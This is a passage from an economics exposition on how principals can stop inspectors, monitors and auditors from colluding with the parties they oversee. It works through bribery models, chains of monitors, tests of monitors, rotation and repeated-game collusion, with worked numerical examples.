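An inspector who knows they are second wants at least *R* to stay silent, but the factory can't tell which inspectors know this. It can offer every inspector at least *R*, which is expensive, or offer less and risk exposure. The threat of *P* now matters to the first inspector, because a second may follow and refuse the bribe.

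With *g* and *s* both at 0.5, *R* at 85 and *P* at 250, the factory has three ways to bribe the inspectors:

| Factory's plan | Bribe to the first | Bribe offered to the second | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer both the full reward | 85 | 85 | 127.5 |
| Offer the second more than the first | 70 | 85 | 112.5 |
| Offer both less and risk a refusal | 67 | 67 | 108.75 |

All three cost more than the fine of 100, so the factory offers nothing and the first inspector reports the violation.

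The first plan costs 85 × 1.5. In the second, the factory uses the size of the bribe to tell the inspectors their positions, making a low offer to the first and a high one to the second. But the factory would like to make the low offer to the second inspector too. An uninformed inspector would believe it and take the money, while an informed one would refuse and cost the factory 100. Inspectors can trust the low offer only if this gamble costs the factory at least as much as paying the second inspector 85. Half the low offer plus half of 100 must therefore come to at least 85, so the low offer must be at least 70. The factory then pays the first inspector 70 and, half the time, pays the second 85.

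With general values, the low offer must be at least (*R* − *sk*)/(1 − *s*). Adding *gR* for the second inspector and requiring the total to reach *k* gives the first condition for preventing collusion:

*R* ≥ *k*/(1 + *g* − *gs*).

In the third plan, the factory makes everyone the same low offer and accepts that informed inspectors will refuse. For every 100 violating factories, there are 100 first visits, 25 second visits by uninformed inspectors and 25 by informed ones. An uninformed inspector is therefore first four times in five. Refusing earns 85 one time in five, or 17 on average. An inspector who accepts has a four-in-five chance of being first and, if first, a one-in-four chance that an informed colleague follows. That makes a 20 percent risk of losing 250, an expected loss of 50. The smallest acceptable bribe is therefore 17 + 50 = 67.

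The factory would pay at most 60. It already expects to lose 25 to the fine, because an informed inspector exposes it a quarter of the time, and it has to pay 1.25 bribes on average out of the remaining 75. Setting the smallest acceptable bribe at or above the largest one the factory would pay gives the second condition:

*R* ≥ [*k* − (*k* + *P*)*gs*]/[*g*(1 − *s*)].

When either condition holds with equality, one of the factory's plans costs the same as the fine, which marks the boundary between collusion and honesty. In the example, the first condition requires *R* to be above 80. If *R* is 85, the second requires *P* to be above 215.

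If the agency tells the second inspector less often, it can pay a smaller reward but needs a harsher punishment. When *s* is 0.25, the reward only has to exceed 73, but a reward of 85 requires a punishment above 445. When *s* is 0.6, a punishment of 177 is enough, but the reward must exceed 83.

The original idea of sending fewer second inspectors and punishing liars more now works, within limits. If *s* is 0.5 and the reward is 98, cutting second visits from 50 to 20 percent of clean reports raises the punishment needed from 202 to 802. But the smallest reward that works also rises, from 80 to 91, and approaches 100 as second visits become rare.

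Kofman and Lawarrée point out that the agency doesn't care whether the second inspector knows their position, since the first never takes a bribe in equilibrium. The agency therefore has no reason to break its promise to randomize what it tells the second inspector. But it does have to pay the second inspector, who finds nothing if everyone is honest, so it is tempted to stop sending one. The same temptation undermined rechecks earlier, and the model excludes it here by fixing *g* in advance.

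### How large a reward the agency can pay

If rewards and punishments were unlimited, the sequential scheme would be unnecessary, because the agency could deter collusion while almost never sending a second inspector. Kofman and Lawarrée cap *R* at *k* because exposing a lie recovers only *k* for the principal. A larger reward might also lead the factory and an inspector to collect it together. If the reward were 130, the factory could bribe the first inspector, arrange for the second to expose the lie, and share the 30 left after paying its fine.

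The paper calls the failure of the two simpler schemes a "knife-edge" result because the failure disappears once *R* can exceed *k*. It uses the result to show how much a little hidden information can do, and does not claim that the result is general.

In practice, rewards may be capped well below *k*, which causes more trouble. With *g* at 0.5 and *R* at 60, the factory can offer every inspector 60. Even an informed inspector has no reason to refuse, and the factory spends 90 on average to avoid a fine of 100. Punishment can't prevent this, because nobody risks being exposed. To prevent it, the reward has to be at least *k*/(1 + *g*), which is 66.7 here and never less than half of *k*. A civil service that could pay a bonus of at most 40 couldn't make the scheme work, whether it sent the inspectors together or one after the other.

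### Inspectors who talk, or meet again

Kofman and Lawarrée say the principal must keep the two monitors from communicating, which they think a government or large company with many monitors could do. The harm from communication depends on what the monitors can do with it.

If the agency sends both inspectors at once, promising each other to lie changes nothing, since each still gains by breaking the promise. But if they could make a binding agreement to lie, the factory could bribe them both for a few dollars, because honest inspectors earn only their wages and any bribe would leave the pair better off.

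When the agency sends the inspectors one after the other, the factory can again hide the violation for an expected 42.5 if the second inspector always learns that a colleague has already visited. That inspector is then in the same position as one whom the agency always tells. The inspectors wouldn't need to speak to each other. The second could find out from a signature in the visitors' book, or from the time of year if the agency makes first visits in spring and second visits in autumn.

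*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) considers two cloud-computing companies that can make binding deals with each other. A customer pays both to do the same calculation and compares their answers. Each company could save work by returning an invented answer, and the customer wouldn't notice if both returned the same one. Each therefore puts down a deposit. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the calculation, and the honest company receives the cheat's deposit, minus the cost of settling the dispute.

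Suppose the fee is 10, the calculation costs 6, the deposit is 40 and settling a dispute costs 25. Each company earns 4 if both answer honestly and 10 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the honest one earns 10 − 6 + 40 − 25 = 19, so neither can trust the other to cheat.

The companies can restore that trust with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. Each company puts a second deposit into the program and loses it if it gives the correct answer. If that deposit is 60, betrayal leaves a company 41 worse off instead of 19 better off, so both cheat. The customer can respond by offering a reward and an exemption from punishment to one company that reports the deal. That company still returns the agreed false answer, so it keeps its second deposit. Each company now expects the other to report any deal it proposes, so neither proposes one.

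An agency could copy this by rewarding an inspector who files a false report as agreed and then confesses, but it would need a way to confirm the confession. Dong and colleagues rely on an honest third party who can redo the calculation, but the tax authority had no such help.

Repeated assignments weaken the scheme even if the inspectors can't make binding deals. Suppose the same two inspectors visit a series of violating factories, each factory pays them 50 apiece, and a single betrayal ends their cooperation for good. With *R* at 60, exposing a colleague gains an inspector 10 today but gives up 50 at every later factory. The inspectors do better to keep colluding if, after each visit, the chance of another joint visit is more than one in six. With *R* at 100, the highest reward allowed, the chance must be more than one in two. An agency with enough inspectors can avoid the problem by rarely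 sending the same pair twice.

### Whether inspectors would reason this way

Kofman and Lawarrée consider only cases where inspectors expect either all of their colleagues to collude or none of them. Partial collusion is even harder in the example with *P* at 250. If half the uninformed inspectors took bribes, an inspector would want a bribe of about 93 to join them, because an uninformed colleague might also refuse. The factory would pay no more than about 56, because it would face a greater risk of exposure.

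Inspectors also have to work out how likely they are to be first, and people may not do this well. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) tested a theory that hiding players' positions in a sequence encourages cooperation. Groups of five took turns to cooperate or defect. Players in the last three places didn't know their position and saw only the choices of the two players before them. According to the theory, they should cooperate if both had cooperated and defect otherwise.

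The 85 subjects cooperated about equally often whatever they had seen. Anwar and colleagues classed about 30 percent of them as following the theory and most of the others as free riders. The experiment had no monitors or bribes, so it is only indirect evidence about inspectors, but it is a reason to set *P* above the bare minimum. An inspector who ignored the possibility of being second would put the chance of exposure at one in four and accept a bribe of 60 unless *P* was above 240. A punishment of 250 would deter this inspector too, but 216 would not.

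### When a second monitor adds nothing

Ortner and Chassang reach a much less hopeful conclusion in an appendix to a 2016 draft of their paper on secret wages. They ask whether a principal who pays known wages can make bribery more expensive by hiring two monitors and comparing their reports.

As in the main model, a monitor loses its wage if the principal finds that its report was false. If the reports disagree and the principal finds nothing, only the monitor that reported a clean factory loses its wage. The agent bribes the monitors in a known order.

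With *b* at 40 and *q* at 0.25, as in the previous section, the agency could deter dumping by paying one inspector a known wage of 160. It could instead pay two inspectors 80 each. If the first takes a bribe, the second can expose the lie, but would earn only the 80 that any honest inspector gets. An inspector who lies loses a quarter of that wage on average, so the second accepts any bribe above 20. The first expects the second to accept, and so also wants 20. The two bribes add up to 40, so bribing both inspectors costs no more than bribing one who is paid twice as much.

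The difference arises mainly because Ortner and Chassang's monitors get no reward for exposing each other. With hard evidence, a reward of 40 for exposing a colleague would let the agency cut the inspectors' extra pay to zero. The second inspector would want at least 40 to stay silent, which would use up the factory's gain from dumping.

The known order also matters because it puts the second monitor in the same position as one whom the principal always informs. Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme also fails to stop collusion in that case. The scheme deters dumping here only because the factory compares its bribes with the 40 it gains by dumping. Once the factory has dumped, it would pay up to 100 in bribes.

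Ortner and Chassang leave out a large reward because their monitors can accuse an innocent agent. As in the previous section, the possibility of false accusations limits the reward to a third of the wage. At that limit, the agency needs to pay each inspector 48, or 96 in total. This is less than 160, but more than the 69 or so that was enough for a single inspector with a similar reward for reporting the factory.

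Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, find a different reason to use more than one corruptible monitor. In the examples above, both inspectors see everything. Dividing the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators instead can leave each with less discretion to collude.

A second monitor can make false accusations more likely. Ortner and Chassang note that when *q* is below one half, their example has another equilibrium in which both monitors accuse the agent regardless of what it has done. If *q* is 0.25, an inspector who expects a colleague to accuse a clean factory keeps their wage 75 percent of the time by making the same accusation and 25 percent by telling the truth. Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors can't make false accusations, because neither can produce evidence against a clean factory.

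## Chains of monitors

Kofman and Lawarrée's inspectors can check each other because nobody can forge their evidence without the factory's help. If an inspector's word alone can convict a factory, someone has to check the accusation. That person's word then needs checking too, and so on.

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traces the problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless to guard a wife because her husband couldn't trust the guards either. Plato had been more hopeful, and a character in his *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Juvenal's view seems to call for an endless series of guards, which Hurwicz notes is not usually available.

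In Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, the principal has an unlimited supply of monitors. Honest reporting still fails if none of them is honest by nature, neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, and rewards are capped.

### Who investigates whom

The agent first decides whether to commit a violation. The first monitor then chooses whether to investigate, at cost *c*. If the agent is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability *l* < 1. The monitor either accuses the agent or announces that it found nothing. It can accuse the agent without proof, and Strulovici calls such an accusation wrongful even if the agent is guilty.

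If the monitor announces that it found nothing, the game ends. If it accuses the agent, a second monitor decides whether to investigate the first, at the same cost and with the same chance of exposing a wrongful accusation. If the second monitor accuses the first, a third decides whether to investigate the second, and so on, with a new monitor at each step.

Each accuser earns a reward, and the principal punishes anyone who is accused, even if a later monitor disputes the charge. A monitor that discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe from the guilty party to stay silent. Only neighbours in the chain can bribe each other, so the tenth monitor can make a deal with the ninth but not with the third.

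### Why the rewards must grow

Suppose the factory faces a fine of 100 and investigations succeed half the time. For now, assume that investigating has no cost and that every inspector does it. As before, the first inspector needs a reward of at least 100 to refuse the factory's bribe, and that reward tempts the inspector to accuse the factory without looking. The second inspector exposes a baseless accusation only half the time, so the punishment for making one must be at least 200.

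The first inspector would now pay up to 200 to keep a wrongful accusation quiet, so the second inspector needs a reward of at least 200. That reward calls for a punishment of at least 400, and the amounts keep doubling:

| Inspector | Smallest reward that beats the bribe | Smallest punishment that prevents blind accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 200 |
| 2nd | 200 | 400 |
| 3rd | 400 | 800 |
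| 10th | 51,200 | 102,400 |

The tenth inspector would need a reward of about $51 million for settling a dispute that began with a $100,000 fine.

For the general argument, let *R*ₙ be the reward of the *n*-th monitor and *P*ₙ its punishment if the next monitor accuses it. The next monitor will refuse a bribe only if

*R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ.

The full condition is slightly stricter because a monitor that makes an honest accusation also risks a false accusation from its successor.

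Let *x* be the chance that the next monitor accuses someone who had no proof. Accusing blindly must not be profitable, which requires

*xP*ₙ ≥ *R*ₙ.

If this fails, making an accusation is always better than closing the case, and a monitor whose investigation finds nothing will accuse anyway. Together the two conditions give

*R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *R*ₙ/*x*.

In the table *x* is one half, so rewards double. But investigations, like the agency's rechecks, are worth paying for only if some reports are false, so in equilibrium some monitors must lie. Some of their successors may accuse them without investigating. These accusations also punish liars, so *x* can be much closer to 1 and the rewards can grow more slowly.

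They still have to grow, because a blind accusation hits honest and dishonest accusers alike. A monitor has a reason to pay for proof only if its successor might really investigate. Having proof then saves it at most *P*ₙ times the chance of a truthful investigation, and this saving must cover *c*. If no reward can exceed *M*, the first condition implies that *P*ₙ can't exceed *M* either, so the chance of a truthful investigation must be at least *c*/*M*. When a truthful investigation does take place, a liar escapes with probability 1 − *l*. The chance that a liar is accused is therefore at most *l*·*c*/*M* + 1 − *c*/*M*, and each reward must be at least *G* times the one before, where

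*G* = 1/(*l*·*c*/*M* + 1 − *c*/*M*).

With *l* = 0.5, *c* = 1 and *M* = 10, at least 10 percent of monitors must investigate truthfully. Even if all the others accuse blindly, a liar faces punishment only 95 percent of the time, so rewards must rise by at least 5.3 percent a round. Nobody would spend 1 on an investigation for a reward below 1, so the rewards start at 1 or more and pass the limit of 10 within 45 rounds.

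Once the principal can't pay the next monitor's reward, that monitor's report doesn't depend on the truth. The monitor before it then gains nothing from having proof, so it won't make the effort to look for any. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first inspector, who never investigates the factory. Strulovici proves that with bounded rewards and imperfect detection, no monitor investigates truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium.

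The chain still unravels completely if the limit is raised. If *M* is 1,000 instead of 10, though, rewards could take about 13,800 rounds to reach the limit, which makes the theorem less convincing as a prediction of behaviour when rewards are generous. The first inspector would have to give up on honesty because of a difficulty thousands of accusations away, and few people reason that far ahead.

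### What the theorem assumes

The proof depends on investigations sometimes failing. If *l* were 1, *G* would also be 1, and the proof would no longer show that rewards must rise. Having a second laboratory retest a sealed water sample may bring *l* close to 1, but interviewing reluctant witnesses doesn't.

The argument also depends on bribes passing from one monitor to the next without losing value. In the factory example, suppose that half of every bribe is lost in laundering. The factory can then offer the first inspector a bribe worth only 50, so a reward of 50 is enough. A punishment of 100 is enough to prevent blind accusations, and a bribe of 100 is again worth only 50 to the second inspector. Rewards can therefore stay at 50 however long the chain is. The argument is also weaker if the punishment is prison and the inspectors own very little, because they can't pay each other what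 avoiding prison is worth to them.

A third assumption is that a monitor can end the chain by staying silent. Strulovici also sketches a version in which the next monitor investigates either way and may catch a predecessor who shirked or hid evidence. Let *l*ₐ be the chance that an investigation exposes a wrongful accusation and *l*ₛ the chance that it exposes a wrongful silence, and let *P*ₐ and *P*ₛ be the two punishments. Even if successors always investigate truthfully, honest reporting requires

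*l*ₐ*P*ₐ + *l*ₛ*P*ₛ ≥ the previous monitor's punishment.

This closely resembles the earlier limit on a single monitor's reward, with the previous monitor's punishment replacing the factory's fine. If *l*ₐ and *l*ₛ add up to less than 1, at least one of the new punishments must be larger than the old one, so punishments grow without limit along some path. If both chances are 0.4, the larger punishment must rise by at least 25 percent a round. If both are 0.6, punishments needn't grow, and this argument no longer rules out honesty. Honesty would still be expensive for the principal, because every inspection would lead to an endless series of others.

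Finally, Strulovici considers only equilibria in which nobody takes a bribe. When the reward is too small to outweigh the bribe, monitors hide everything they actually discover, so any accusation the public hears must be a lie. The theorem therefore concerns honest reporting and doesn't show that corrupt monitors are useless for deterrence.

### Corrupt superiors

A police officer who takes a bribe may later have to pay one to a superior who finds out. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, model this recursion, with the officer bargaining over both bribes. Mishra (2004), in *Corruption*, concludes that a second layer of supervision makes bribes less attractive even when the superior is corrupt.

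In the running example, suppose nobody can invent evidence. An honest superior who finds a hidden violation costs the inspector and the factory 300 between them, and rechecking 27 percent of clean reports keeps the inspector honest. A corrupt superior who earns no reward for reporting them, and takes half the joint gain, costs them only 150. The agency can still keep the inspector honest by raising the recheck rate to 53 percent.

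If a third official, equally corrupt, catches the superior as often as the superior catches the inspector, a caught superior would lose 200 if reported and has to pay the third official 100 for silence. The superior foresees this and charges the inspector and the factory more. A recheck rate of 46 percent is then enough to make the inspector report honestly, so the third official never receives a bribe, although all three officials would take a profitable one.

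This works where Strulovici's chain fails because the officials can't make false accusations, inspecting costs them nothing, and the agency has fixed the rate of rechecks. Under those conditions, a reward of 100 for the first inspector would also work, so a hierarchy is most useful to an agency that can't pay that much. Mishra's *Hierarchies, incentives and collusion in a model of enforcement* likewise finds that the arrangement of supervisors matters most when rewards and penalties are limited. Having several supervisors watch the same agent tends to produce less corruption than placing one supervisor above another, but it doesn't always leave society better off.

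The type of reward also matters. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998) studies auditors who take bribes from taxpayers. If auditors are rewarded for the evasion they detect, truthful reporting needs no hierarchy in the short run, but no hierarchy is large enough to sustain it in the long run. This is possibly because auditors earn no such rewards from honest taxpayers, so those who expect to return would rather let the evasion continue. Rewards tied to the tax collected can sustain honesty, and the number of levels in the hierarchy then affects the government's net revenue. The paper also endorses Basu and colleagues' conclusion that a small reward can stop a large leak because each person in a chain of bribes usually gets only a small share.

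### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz thought a finite number of guards might be enough. The first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He says the circle works if being watched makes a guard truthful, but this assumes most of what he needs to prove.

Strulovici's main objection is that each guard has some control over the people who guard him. Suppose the second guard catches the first stealing. The first can offer to overlook the third guard's lapses if the third overlooks the second's. The second then has a reason to keep quiet. In a chain of strangers, the first guard would have nothing to offer the third except money.

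In Hurwicz's better examples, someone has their own reason to act. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt police, and want to because the police are supposed to protect them. In another case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that helped their own careers and protected them from blame. Neither case requires an infinite series of guards or an official who is honest by nature, but both require an audience that can tell a real success from a false one, which Strulovici's principal cannot do.

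A few rules need no guards. Hurwicz mentions parking-lot exits that slash the tyres of cars leaving the wrong way, and tribes that punished offenders by leaving them on an island without a boat.

### Testing the monitor

A principal can also create some violations so that it knows what the monitor should find. Rahman (2012) uses this idea in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* to motivate a monitor whose observations are private and take effort to make.

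Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count. So Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't.

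Suppose Bob would accept $5 for the effort of counting, and Ann tests him by taking money one night in ten. She could pay him $5.56 when he correctly reports no mismatch and $50 when he correctly reports one. If he guesses without counting, he earns $5 a night on average, whichever report he makes. If he counts, he earns $10 on average, which is also worth $5 to him after the effort. Ann therefore only has to raise both payments slightly to make counting his best choice. If she tests him one night in a hundred, the larger payment rises to about $500. Rahman accepts that very rare tests may require payments nobody can afford.

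Airport security agencies add images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch. Police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand in all of it. These tests end the chain of monitors because the tester already knows the answer and doesn't need another monitor to find it.

Ann can test Bob alone, but often the principal needs the agent's help to test the monitor. In Rahman's main example, Robinson monitors a worker called Friday. The principal usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches the instruction. If Friday tells Robinson what the instruction was, Friday can rest on a day when he should be working, Robinson can report that he worked without checking, and the principal will pay them both.

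Rahman calls this an "overt failure to be collusion-proof." A modified contract removes Friday's reason to reveal the instruction for free, but can't stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman says collusion-proof incentives become possible with a second worker. Strulovici raises the opposite danger, that the principal and the agent collude against the monitor. If an inspector catches a factory dumping waste, for instance, the factory could pay an official at the agency to say that the dumping was a test.

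In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed another solution: let the monitor own the firm and keep its profits. Rahman objects that an owner who pays Friday's wages has an incentive not to confirm that Friday earned them.

### When the evidence runs out

In the chain above, each monitor investigates the one before. In Strulovici's *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), investigators instead study the same fact, one after another. The principal can reward them however it likes for agreeing or disagreeing with later reports, but honesty can fail even without bribes.

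An athlete's doping test usually uses two samples: one laboratory tests the first, and a second laboratory checks the result by testing the other. No sample is left to check the second laboratory, so it can report whatever suits it. If it doesn't care what it reports, it won't bother to run the test. Its report then carries no information about the athlete, and comparing the two reports can't show whether the first laboratory was honest. The first laboratory therefore has no reason to run its test either.

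The same logic holds for a thousand samples if each test uses one up. Honest testing would fail at the last sample, and the prospect of that failure makes it fail at every earlier sample too. Paradoxically, the investigators leave the evidence untouched because it might run out. More precisely, for every number *k* there is a threshold such that nobody investigates if the chance that at least *k* pieces of evidence exist is below it.

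Some evidence doesn't run out, because anyone can recheck a mathematical proof or weigh an electron again. Strulovici shows that with such evidence, self-interested investigators can learn the truth with any desired precision if the rewards and punishments are large enough. The principal rewards reports that later findings support and punishes those they contradict. An investigator who goes against an almost settled view gets a large reward if the view is eventually overturned, and a mild punishment if it isn't. Honesty is also possible with a finite supply of evidence, if each discovery leaves a steady chance of more to find.

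Copying evidence doesn't always solve the problem. Over fifteen years, police in Germany, Austria and France found the same woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes and took her for a serial killer. Her DNA was on their cotton swabs because she worked in the factory that made them, so laboratories could not have learned anything about the crimes by retesting the samples.

The investigators could instead report at the same time, much like the two inspectors in the previous section. Strulovici thinks this only moves the problem to the authority that collects the reports, which may want a particular answer and help the investigators agree on it. The investigators might also agree on an answer without help. And if there is only one piece of evidence to find, such as a murder weapon, two honest investigators can't both find it.

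### A few honest monitors

Hurwicz used "intervenors" to mean people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others. He believed that they exist, perhaps in small numbers, and that societies try to appoint them as judges, but he argued that enforcement can succeed without them. Strulovici thinks they are often necessary.

In the factory example, suppose the second inspector always investigates and never takes bribes. The first inspector needs a reward of 100 and a punishment of 200, as before, but the second needs no reward, and the chain stops there. If only one in ten second inspectors is honest and the others never investigate, a false accusation is discovered 5 percent of the time, so the punishment has to be 2,000. In Strulovici's account too, the stakes have to rise in inverse proportion to the chance that a later monitor is honest.

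A monitor's reputation for honesty matters as much as its honesty. The principal can use the second doping laboratory's report to keep the first one honest as long as everyone trusts the second, even if that trust is misplaced. An honest laboratory that nobody trusts can't discipline anyone. A scandal can therefore make other monitors less honest by making them doubt the monitors who come after them. Strulovici suggests that this is also why witnesses swear oaths in court, where evidence runs out, while physicists don't swear them in the laboratory.

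The position of the honest monitors also matters. If the first honest inspector in the factory example were tenth in line, the ninth would already need a reward of 25,600 and face a punishment of 51,200. An agency with only a few honest people should therefore have them check the first inspectors' accusations, where each can keep many inspectors honest before the rewards and punishments grow along the chain.

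## How an unenforceable agreement is kept or broken

No court will enforce a bribe, so an inspector can take a factory's money and report the factory anyway, and a factory can refuse to pay an inspector who has already kept quiet. Most of the models so far assume that both sides keep their word.

A deal that covers a single visit is hard to keep. In the running example with *q* at 0.05, a bribe of 32 would leave the inspector with 22 after the expected loss from rechecks, compared with 20 for an honest report, and the factory would come out 3 ahead. But suppose the inspector has to hide the evidence before being paid. Once the evidence is gone, the factory has nothing more to fear from the inspector and can keep the 32. The inspector expects this and would report any violation, so the factory doesn't dump.

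Paying in advance fails too. Once the inspector has the 32, he or she still gains 20 by reporting the factory and expects to lose 10 by staying silent. Paying half before and half after doesn't help, because the factory would withhold the second half, and the inspector would take the first half and report.

A direct swap can work if the evidence is a single object. The inspector could sell the factory the only sealed water sample for cash. But if the inspector had secretly kept a second sample, he or she could still report the factory or come back for more money.

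### When both expect to meet again

The two sides have more reason to keep a deal if breaking it would rule out future deals. Suppose the same inspector visits the same factory once every period, and neither knows when the visits will end. While they collude, the factory dumps its waste each period, the inspector hides the evidence, and the factory then pays a bribe *B*. If either breaks the deal, they never trust each other again. The factory complies from then on, the inspector would report any violation, and neither earns anything extra. This outcome is credible because it is the equilibrium of the game without side agreements.

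Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives at the next visit. If *d* is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now.

The factory is most tempted to cheat when the evidence is gone and the bribe is due. Refusing to pay saves it *B*. Paying preserves a profit of *b* − *B* − *qD* in every later period, which is worth *d*(*b* − *B* − *qD*)/(1 − *d*) today. Comparing the two, the factory pays as long as

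*B* ≤ *d*(*b* − *qD*).

The inspector's temptation comes earlier, before hiding the evidence. An honest report earns *R* once, and then the factory stops dumping. Hiding the evidence earns *B* − *qL* now and in every later period, worth (*B* − *qL*)/(1 − *d*) altogether. The inspector therefore hides it as long as

*B* ≥ *qL* + (1 − *d*)*R*.

Some bribe satisfies both conditions, and collusion can last, when

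*d*(*b* − *qD*) ≥ *qL* + (1 − *d*)*R*.

With *q* at 0.05, this becomes 35*d* ≥ 10 + 20(1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 0.55. If *d* is 0.9, any bribe between 12 and 31.5 will keep the deal going.

A long relationship can support deals that wouldn't be worth making as one-off contracts. At *q* = 0.1, a factory that makes the offer wouldn't dump in a one-off deal, even if a court would enforce the bribe, because buying the inspector's silence would cost it 40 and rechecks another 10. A patient pair would still collude, because the reward for reporting adds less to the bribe. In a one-off deal, the factory has to compensate the inspector for the whole reward of 20. In a long relationship, an inspector who reports collects the reward only once, so at *d* = 0.9 the reward adds only 2 to the bribe at each visit.

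For the same reason, large rewards are less effective against old partners. A reward of 100 stops every one-off bribe in the running example. But with *q* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.9, the inspector would give up that reward for a regular bribe of 20, and the factory would pay up to 31.5. The reward would have to exceed 215 to break the deal.

For simplicity, the illustration assumes that the two are equally patient, that each can see whether the other has kept the deal, and that discovery costs them money but doesn't end their relationship. If discovery ended it, *d* would have to be at least 0.57 instead of 0.55. Meeting the condition on *d* makes lasting collusion possible but not certain, since honest reporting at every visit remains an equilibrium however patient they are.

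The open ending matters most. If both knew that the tenth visit was the last, the factory wouldn't pay for silence at that visit and the inspector would report. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating at the ninth visit or, by the same reasoning, at any earlier one. People may not reason this way in practice. Tirole also cites a 1982 result by David Kreps and others that cooperation can emerge despite a fixed ending when players have incomplete information about each other.

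### Moving monitors around

An agency can shorten these relationships by replacing its inspectors. If it replaces the inspector with probability *p* before each visit, the future matters less to both sides, and *d*(1 − *p*) replaces *d* in the condition. With *q* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.9, collusion breaks down when *p* is above about 0.39, so that the average inspector stays for fewer than about two and a half visits.

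| *q* | Lowest *d* at which collusion can last | Replacement rate that breaks it when *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Above 63% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | Above 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | Above 11% |
| 0.12 | 0.92 | None needed |
| 0.15 | Collusion can't last | None needed |

Rotation and rechecks substitute for each other. An agency that raises its recheck rate from 5 to 10 percent can leave inspectors in place for an average of about nine visits.

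These figures assume that a new inspector doesn't know how the factory treated the last one. If inspectors tell each other which factories pay, a factory that cheats one of them loses its deals with all of them. At *d* = 0.9, the bribes would then continue even if the agency sent a different inspector every time. An inspector who will never return wants at least 30 to hide a violation, and the factory would pay up to 31.5 to protect its reputation.

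Tirole argued in 1985 that secret deals are usually implicit understandings, held together mainly by repetition. In short relationships, a sense of honour, social custom or a fear of hurting someone face to face may hold them together instead. He also argued that long relationships make it easier for a monitor and an agent to keep promises to each other at the principal's expense. This was his answer to the puzzle that existing theory seemed to favour long relationships in every case. Economists at the time mostly saw them as an advantage, because they discourage opportunism and give the principal more information about performance.

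As evidence, he pointed to organisations that encourage or require supervisors to change jobs, and to France's *grands corps*, elite groups of civil servants who move between organisations. Companies also hire consultants, who are expensive and may learn less than insiders but don't stay long enough to build up favours. Anonymous peer review at academic journals similarly turns the relationship between referee and author into a single encounter. None of this is strong evidence for the theory, since organisations also move people around to train them or keep them interested.

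A monitor may also have a long relationship with the principal, which gives it a reason to stay loyal. Tirole expected the agent to have more influence over the monitor than the principal does in many cases. The agent knows what it did and can tell at once whether the monitor covered for it, while the principal may need years of reports to judge the monitor's loyalty. People near the top of a hierarchy also tend to move more often than people further down.

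### Auditors who fear losing a client

*Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) studies collusion without bribes. Auditors often keep quiet because they want the same client next year, and a rule against side payments doesn't remove that motive.

In one model, a manager wants to continue a project whether or not it is good, and the shareholders want to stop it if it is bad. The auditor always learns the truth but sometimes has no proof of it. The auditor also earns more from this client than it could elsewhere, because changing auditors is costly for the client. The manager can therefore threaten to fire an auditor who gives an honest but unproven warning.

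In Acemoglu's model, firing the auditor doesn't alarm the shareholders, because auditors occasionally fail at other duties, such as detecting internal fraud, and the shareholders can't see why an auditor left. If auditors normally hide bad news, none are fired for honesty, so the shareholders attribute every dismissal to incompetence. If a fired auditor did speak up, the shareholders would take it as an excuse for losing the job.

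Suppose the client is worth 10 a year more to the auditor than its next best option. With *d* at 0.9, keeping the client from next year on is worth 90. The shareholders could offer the auditor a bonus of more than 90 for reporting a bad project. They could also rely on the courts. If an auditor who hides bad news has a 20 percent chance of losing a lawsuit, damages of more than 450 will make honesty the better choice.

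The bonus is expensive because the shareholders can't recover it by lowering the auditor's fee, which market conditions keep high. Damages instead reduce what the auditor gains from its privileged position. Acemoglu concludes that a flat fee combined with the threat of lawsuits can work better than a bonus, and that shareholders may prefer to leave some bad news hidden rather than pay bonuses large enough to get the auditor to report it.

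Acemoglu gets nearly the opposite result in a one-off model with enforceable bribes. In that model, the auditor dislikes risk and earns no more than it could elsewhere. Courts sometimes blame an honest auditor who missed a problem, so shareholders have to pay the auditor more to accept that risk. Rewarding reports directly is therefore cheaper than relying on lawsuits, which are at best a supplement. The repeated model drops the auditor's dislike of risk, which may explain part of the advantage lawsuits have there. Still, the repeated model better matches how real auditors are paid and disciplined.

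Another remedy that follows from the model is to change the relationship between the manager and the auditor. Shareholders could take away the manager's power to fire the auditor, or give the auditor's other duties to a different firm so that a dismissal would look more suspicious. A more competitive audit market would leave each auditor with less to lose from being dismissed.

Whether an auditor reports honestly may also depend on what other auditors would do. Suppose a manager threatens to fire an auditor for reporting a problem, but the shareholders would wait to hear from the replacement before deciding about the project. If the replacement would also tell the truth, the manager gains nothing by firing the first auditor, and both can be honest. But the threat can keep the first auditor quiet if the replacement would hide the problem. Either pattern can persist, so two countries with the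 same audit laws could differ greatly in how honestly their auditors report.

### Monitors who stay too long

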